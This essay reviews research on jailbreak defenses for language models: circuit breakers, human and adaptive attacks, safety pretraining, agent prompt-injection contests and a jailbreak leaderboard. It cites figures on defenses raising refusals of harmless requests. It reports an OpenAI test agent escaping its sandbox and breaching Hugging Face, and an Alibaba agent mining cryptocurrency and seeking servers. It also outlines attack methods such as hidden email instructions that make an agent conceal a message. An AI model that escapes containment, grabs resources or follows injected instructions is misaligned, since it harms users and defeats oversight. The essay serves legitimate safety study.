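The adversarially trained Mistral supports Kolter's objection. Its developers trained it against GCG, and it resisted GCG better than the version with circuit breakers, but PAIR still succeeded 60 percent of the time. It also did much worse on MT-Bench, whereas circuit breakers left the score almost unchanged. Zou and colleagues describe Cygnet's improvement as roughly two orders of magnitude. The averages in the table give a factor of about 48, which is still very large.

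Circuit breakers also worked on a model that reads images. The researchers altered pictures pixel by pixel to make the model comply with 133 harmful prompts, and circuit breakers reduced its compliance from 91 to 14.3 percent. In a test of 100 harmful requests to use software tools, the attacker forced the model to begin its reply with the tool's name. Circuit breakers reduced compliance from 82 to 14 percent.

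*AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) independently supports the results on automatic attacks. Its researchers trained a model to generate large numbers of GCG-style suffixes and tested them on a version of Llama 2 with circuit breakers. None of the suffixes worked on their 100 test requests, so they tried the full AdvBench set and succeeded on 10 of 520.

It is harder to judge how much circuit breakers increase refusals of ordinary users' harmless requests. Llama 3 refused 2.2 percent of 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT conversations, and 6.2 percent once circuit breakers were added. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6 percent. Thompson and Sklar (2024) found in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that the refusal rate rose from 4 to 38.5 percent on a benchmark of harmless requests that contain alarming words. The model with circuit breakers refused to help someone with Covid who asked for treatment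 "without breaking the law".

Both results seem to be correct. In the online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the reviewers reran the test on real conversations and got similar figures. Most people would rarely notice the extra refusals, but a nurse or a criminal lawyer might notice them all the time. The refusals also make the low attack success rates less impressive, because the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to make it refuse more.

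### The competition and the human testers

Kolter's most striking evidence in October 2024 was the month-long competition that the deployed model had withstood. INSAIT called the model "a specially designed LLM", but neither INSAIT nor Kolter named it, gave the rules or the number of attackers, or explained what counted as a break. It was probably a version of Cygnet, since Kolter wrote that "we" had deployed it and Cygnet was Gray Swan's own model. Gray Swan sells such defenses, so the result was also useful advertising for the company.

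The missing rules matter a lot. A model can withstand a contest that requires one prompt to work on a long list of requests, yet still give harmful answers to many of those requests when attackers try them one at a time. It also matters whether attackers may hold a conversation with the model, and whether separate filters check its output.

Experienced testers working with the data company Scale AI had already broken Cygnet that summer. They attacked it through Gray Swan's programming interface, with the company's permission, between 27 July and 7 August 2024. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that they succeeded on 169 of 240 HarmBench behaviors, or 70.4 percent. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of zero for every attack on Cygnet that used ordinary text. The testers' successful attacks took 16.5 minutes on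 average.

The testers could chat with the model but had no access to its parameters. Up to three people tried each behavior, for at most 30 minutes each, and a success counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o classified the answer as harmful. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the testers succeeded on 51.7 percent of behaviors, while six automatic attacks taken together succeeded on 8.3 percent. The testers succeeded on 75.4 and 87.9 percent of behaviors against two other defenses, and circuit breakers were still the best of the four defenses tested. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automatic results too closely, because the people could use several turns of conversation and the programs had only one.

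The two results may differ because Gray Swan improved its model before the competition, or because the competition task was harder. But nothing in the October abstract indicates that testers had broken Cygnet on most of a standard benchmark two months earlier.

The testers also reported that certain words made the protected Llama produce gibberish, and that they could not recover the conversation afterward. One tester wrote that even a question about what doctors do could trigger this, because the answer would eventually mention disease.

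### Why conversations get through

Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft tested multi-turn conversations in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). They made 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful objectives, using conversations of up to ten turns. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, 54.2 percent of attempts succeeded, only slightly fewer than against the original model.

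To find out why, they trained a small classifier to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the model's internal representations. It was right on 99.9 percent of single-turn examples. They then applied it to the harmful final replies from five successful attacks. The more of the earlier conversation the model was given, the fewer tokens of the reply the classifier marked as harmful. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request, the representations of the same reply moved back toward those of the harmful examples.

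This evidence comes from five conversations with one small model, but it contradicts a central assumption in the argument for circuit breakers, that the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on how the attacker obtained it. Adding long conversations to the harmful examples might well help, but developers would then be collecting attacks again, which circuit breakers were supposed to make unnecessary.

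### Adaptive attacks

The most damaging test came from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that developers had been testing their defenses against old collections of jailbreaks or general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defense. They designed adaptive attacks against 12 defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The success rate exceeded 90 percent for most of the 12 and was 100 percent against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

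| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful representations | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
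| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Each row uses a benchmark suited to that defense, so the figures don't rank the defenses. They do show that the earlier tests were weak evidence of robustness. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on the same benchmark of agent tasks, but with a fixed set of attacks.

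Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of scenarios, their automatic search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. Simple programs had always been much better than people at attacking image classifiers, but a company that tests language models only with programs will miss attacks that people find.

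Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that train on known attacks, and conclude that such training does not carry over to new ones. That description fits the method poorly, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers to avoid training on attacks. The 100 percent result still stands, and it is consistent with two earlier findings. Thompson and Sklar got past the defense in 2024 by adjusting an existing white-box attack, though they tried only one request. Other researchers made three simple changes to the input embedding attack, without any tuning, and the protected models' resistance to it fell to zero.

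### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that they never aimed for complete security. One participant in the discussion of Thompson and Sklar's review wanted to know how much harder a defense makes the attacker's work, and would have considered it a very strong result if a defense quadrupled the number of runs per successful GCG attack. Nasr and colleagues can't answer that question because they tested only whether each defense could be broken, and deliberately gave themselves plenty of computing power to do it. They accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

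The best evidence that models have become harder to break comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for their developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team took about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked reliably across many harmful requests on the first model, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours on the second. His team has still broken every model it has tested, but he calls the change real progress, though he admits that time is a rough measure. He attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment by the companies, for example in separate classifiers and extra training, and much less to the models becoming more capable.

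Kolter's phrase "practical robustness" fits this kind of progress, since it means that the attackers a system is likely to face usually fail with the time and skill they have. Guaranteed robustness requires a proof, as with the certified defenses for image classifiers, and nobody has offered one for circuit breakers. A month without a break is evidence of practical robustness but almost no evidence of guaranteed robustness. Nasr and colleagues point out that cryptography also relies on how much computation an attack takes, but breaking it would take more than any existing technology can provide. A defense that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in a day is much weaker.

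Even so, needing seven hours stops most casual users and gives a company time to notice suspicious activity and close the account. This protection is much weaker once an attacker shares a jailbreak that works on many requests, because everyone else can copy it in seconds until the company blocks it. With an open model there is no account to close, and Davies reports much less progress where attackers can change the parameters. Circuit breakers are therefore most useful in a model that a company keeps on its own servers and watches closely.

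## The position since 2025: agents, pretraining and the order of risks

Kolter remained fairly hopeful about jailbreaks in 2025, but he now treated them as one problem among several. The abstract for his ICLR and Caltech talks covers robustness to jailbreaks, safety pretraining, and ways to stop people from copying a model through its answers. His April talk at the Simons Institute was part of a workshop on how to keep even superintelligent language models safe, according to IVADO. In Paris that February, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had asked him about AI's broader dangers, and Kolter (2025), in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, predicted the order in which they would arrive.

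### Building safety in or adding it afterwards

Kolter complained in 2023 that refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues, including Kolter, tried to change what a model learns in the first place.

The team ran two classifiers over a large collection of web pages. Each classifier scored every page for harm from 0 (harmless) to 5, and the team kept the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible. A language model then rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining why the subject is sensitive. For example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and gives a reason. The team also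 turned those dialogues into short articles of moral education.

The researchers inserted a warning token at 5 percent of the positions in harmful text, so the model learned to expect the token wherever text turned harmful. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and drops the half in which the warning token is most likely to come next. Suppose the token's probability is 0.30, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.01 after four continuations. The search drops the first two, even if one of them is the most natural way to go on, and chooses between the others by ordinary probability.

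Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Before any refusal training, the ordinary model completed 44 percent of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11 percent. After refusal training, all the models refused almost everything. They were then fine-tuned on grade-school math problems, which can weaken refusals, and tested on how often they complied with harmful requests. From the third row on, each row of the table adds one ingredient to the row above.

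| Pretraining data | Compliance after math training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmless text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning token added | 8.4% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model worse than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The timing of the warning token also mattered. When they introduced it only during fine-tuning, compliance was about 30 percent.

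These are good results for a small model, but they mainly show that it still refuses harmful requests after further training. The requests came from standard lists such as HarmBench and AdvBench, so the figures are little evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker who searches for a jailbreak. Anyone running their own copy could also leave out the search that uses the warning token.

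Kolter's group had also studied unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model after training. For their TOFU benchmark, they taught models facts about invented authors and then tried to make the models forget those facts. Since the authors don't exist, the models could not have learned about them anywhere else. According to one attendee's notes on the ICLR keynote, forgetting made the models less useful.

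Another option is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, favors this in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* and points out that OpenAI did it for its open model gpt-oss. In Paris, Kolter disagreed with cutting out all knowledge of biology, because the knowledge that helps someone build a weapon also helps others develop vaccines. The 43.8 percent result measures a model's willingness to help, not whether it knows enough to be dangerous, so it doesn't support his view. A model trained without any text about pathogens could agree to help with a weapon and have nothing useful to offer.

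Gradient routing might satisfy both of them. This method steers dangerous capabilities into separate parts of a model during pretraining, so that the developer can later remove those parts or restrict them to approved users. Ethan Roland, a researcher at AE Studio, discusses it in Into AI Safety's *Pretraining Safety w/ Ethan Roland*.

The best-protected commercial models nevertheless get much of their protection from safeguards that developers added afterwards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards in its tests to more than a year of work on layered defenses. Kolter's company, Gray Swan, sells one such layer, called Cygnal. In a 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, he described it as a model that checks an agent's messages and tool calls for violations of a customer's rules. In 2023 he had objected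 that an attacker can fool the filter as well as the chatbot, but in the interview he argued that a model trained specifically for filtering does the job much better than a general one.

Filters don't help once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because users can run the model without the filters. Gleave said that FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break an open model. Pretraining therefore matters most for open models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic texts to the pretraining data improved alignment, complemented later training and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

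Gleave thinks developers hold back because pretraining is the most expensive stage and nobody wants to disturb it. He estimated that FAR.AI could pretrain a close replica of a small Nvidia model for about $100,000, and one with 120 billion parameters for about $2 million. Researchers outside the big companies could therefore test safety pretraining on much larger models than Kolter's team used.

Copying a model can also defeat its safeguards. Kolter pointed out in Paris that a company can guard its parameters perfectly and still lose much of their value, because anyone allowed to query the model can distill a copy from its answers. Someone may then release the copy openly, and it need not refuse anything. Antidistillation sampling, another project of his group, is meant to produce answers that are useful to readers but poor for training a copy.

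According to the attendee's notes on the ICLR keynote, Kolter asked whether researchers were addressing only superficial safety problems, and whether they could identify the underlying ones. Safety pretraining goes deeper than adding a few refusals at the end of training, but researchers still judge it by whether the model refuses. Kolter also asked whether better models might solve these problems by themselves.

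### Whether more capable models are more robust

By 2026 Kolter thought models were getting better at resisting attacks, but he told Latent Space that the improvement came from explicit training, not from making them bigger.

Robustness matters more for agents, which use tools and act for the user, than for chatbots. Kolter explained the danger using the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta". An agent is at risk when it reads text from untrusted sources, has access to private information and can send information out. Many useful agents meet all three conditions, including any that can handle someone's email.

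In spring 2025, Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. In one scenario, an attacker had to persuade a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user it had been told was 14. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 62,000 successes against 22 models, and every model failed on every type of forbidden behavior. Instructions hidden in outside data worked 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for direct requests in a chat. More capable models tended to resist attacks somewhat better, with large exceptions. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly more robust.

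In a later contest, participants used hidden instructions to try to make an agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. For example, instructions in a marketing email might make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Kolter was a senior author, and several co-authors worked for companies whose models were in the contest, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

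Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on a test of graduate-level science, yet attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8 percent of the time. Across all 13 models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. But with so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.3, so the study does not rule out that more capable models are substantially harder to attack.

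Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable models: 1.3 percent of the time on Haiku, 1.0 percent on Sonnet and 0.5 percent on Opus. Size might explain the difference, or Anthropic might have trained its larger models more thoroughly against attacks; the contest results don't establish which. But across the contest, models of similar ability sometimes differed greatly in robustness, which supports Kolter's claim that developers can't rely on size.

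Reasoning before acting might help more, since it gives a model a chance to notice an attack. The evidence from Gray Swan's contests is thin. In 2025, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. Dziemian and colleagues switched reasoning off for most models. When they later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35 percent worked without reasoning and 30 percent with it. Gleave is more optimistic about training a model to reason specifically about whether to refuse, which he thinks improves the decision and makes the reasoning easier for a monitor to read.

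The strongest evidence that targeted work is effective comes from FAR.AI's tests of July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks designed with expert guidance. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

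| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

All four were leading models, so general ability does not explain the gap. Random search even found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for the older Grok 4.3. Both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted requests about biological weapons much better than requests about chemical ones. Gleave said that developers had started with biology and given it the most attention, and that safe and dangerous questions are easier to tell apart in that field.

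Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, including GCG. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore show only that familiar attacks that require few resources no longer work on them. That is still a marked improvement, because FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) had reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of the earlier models GPT-5 and Opus 4.

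Gleave had worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and mostly thought it unsolvable, but over this period he came to believe that defenders have the advantage when someone wants detailed, harmful help from a language model. Faint noise can fool an image classifier, but an attack of this kind succeeds only if the language model understands the harmful request and keeps working on it for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor, and the model's reasoning usually reveals what it is doing.

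Five days after the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers' safeguards "are not robust", because researchers keep finding ways around them. This is compatible with his optimism if a defense can be worth having even when a determined expert can break it in a few weeks. But his argument applies much better to misuse than to prompt injection. An attacker who wants an agent to hide one email needs only one wrong action, and the agent may not recognize that action as harmful.

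Attackers are improving as well. Kolter said that Shade, Gray Swan's automated red-teaming system, had become "quite a bit better" than people at breaking models. He said general-purpose models are bad at this work, partly because they refuse to do it, so Gray Swan trains specialized ones on data from human attackers. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, immediately qualified the claim, saying that Shade finds more breaks in a fixed time on a specific set of tasks but that he did not think it was superhuman yet. Even that would be a big change from the contest Nasr and colleagues ran, in which people collectively beat the automatic search. FAR.AI's results suggest that human judgment is still valuable, since expert guidance produced far more universal jailbreaks from half as many attacks.

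Gray Swan has repeated its prompt injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dziemian and colleagues had planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round.

### Which danger comes first

In Paris, Kolter expected the risks of AI to develop in three stages. The first is manipulation by third parties, mainly through prompt injection, and he thought it had already arrived. He said he could not let an AI answer his email, because a stranger might write to it and get it to send a university acceptance letter. He considered such manipulation the main obstacle to the widespread use of agents, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to fix it.

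The next stage is misuse, when systems become capable enough to help malicious users build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In the final stage, people lose control of the AI and it does the damage itself. Kolter said these risks would evolve in "exactly that order", but he wanted people to work on all of them immediately because the later ones would be much more harmful. He admitted that he did little research on loss of control. He said of earlier work on the subject that he "thought it was speculative a few years ago" but no longer did.

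In a podcast from Carnegie Mellon University, Kolter described four categories of risk, adding the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health. These harms don't require an attacker or an AI that escapes control, so they fit poorly into a sequence of security problems.

Shlegeris doubted that people would keep AI systems tightly restricted for long. He had built an agent that ran commands on his computer, each only after he pressed a key, and the obvious next step was to remove that requirement. Checking every command is tedious, and an agent with no more access than an untrusted contractor can't do much of anyone's work. Kolter replied that removing the key press would not amount to full autonomy. He thought the dangerous step would be to run an agent on a machine that holds the agent's own parameters and code. Shlegeris asked how likely it was that OpenAI was already doing this,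 and Kolter said that as far as he knew, no such system existed.

Kolter's distinction is reasonable, but an agent can do serious harm without access to its own parameters. Practice has also moved in the direction Shlegeris expected. Kolter told Latent Space that by 2026 agents commonly ran with all their user's permissions, though he thought this would have to change soon.

They also discussed systems that companies use only internally. Kolter observed that most debate about governing AI concerns released products. He accepted that internal systems might one day be the bigger worry, but did not expect this soon and was more concerned about very capable systems in the hands of the public. Shlegeris added that the evidence about loss of control might stay ambiguous even when the risk had become high. Kolter had no real answer to this. He said that judgments about which research reduces the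 risk were "just vibes", and he hoped people would be ready to change their views quickly.

Events since then have not followed his order exactly. In the 2026 interview, Gray Swan's founders still expected the first major public breach to come through prompt injection, although they said attacks had already caused real damage that victims did not always publicize. Misuse was well under way. The Cognitive Revolution describes a hacking group that used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw before Google disrupted it. It also cites Cambridge researchers who found that the militant group Boko Haram used language models to troubleshoot explosives and taught its members how to jailbreak them.

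Then an OpenAI agent in an internal test escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test. Gleave interpreted the incident as reward hacking, finding an unintended way to score well, and blamed poor monitoring more than any surprising change in the model's goals. He was arguably more worried by ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency and tried to rent servers elsewhere, because its behavior looked more like an AI acquiring resources for itself.

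Neither case is the uncontrollable, self-improving AI that Kolter described as the final stage. His order could still hold for the worst version of each risk. But the OpenAI incident counts against his expectation about internal systems, which he had stated less than two years earlier. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Kolter's committee has the final say over releases at OpenAI, but that comes too late when a model does its damage during testing.
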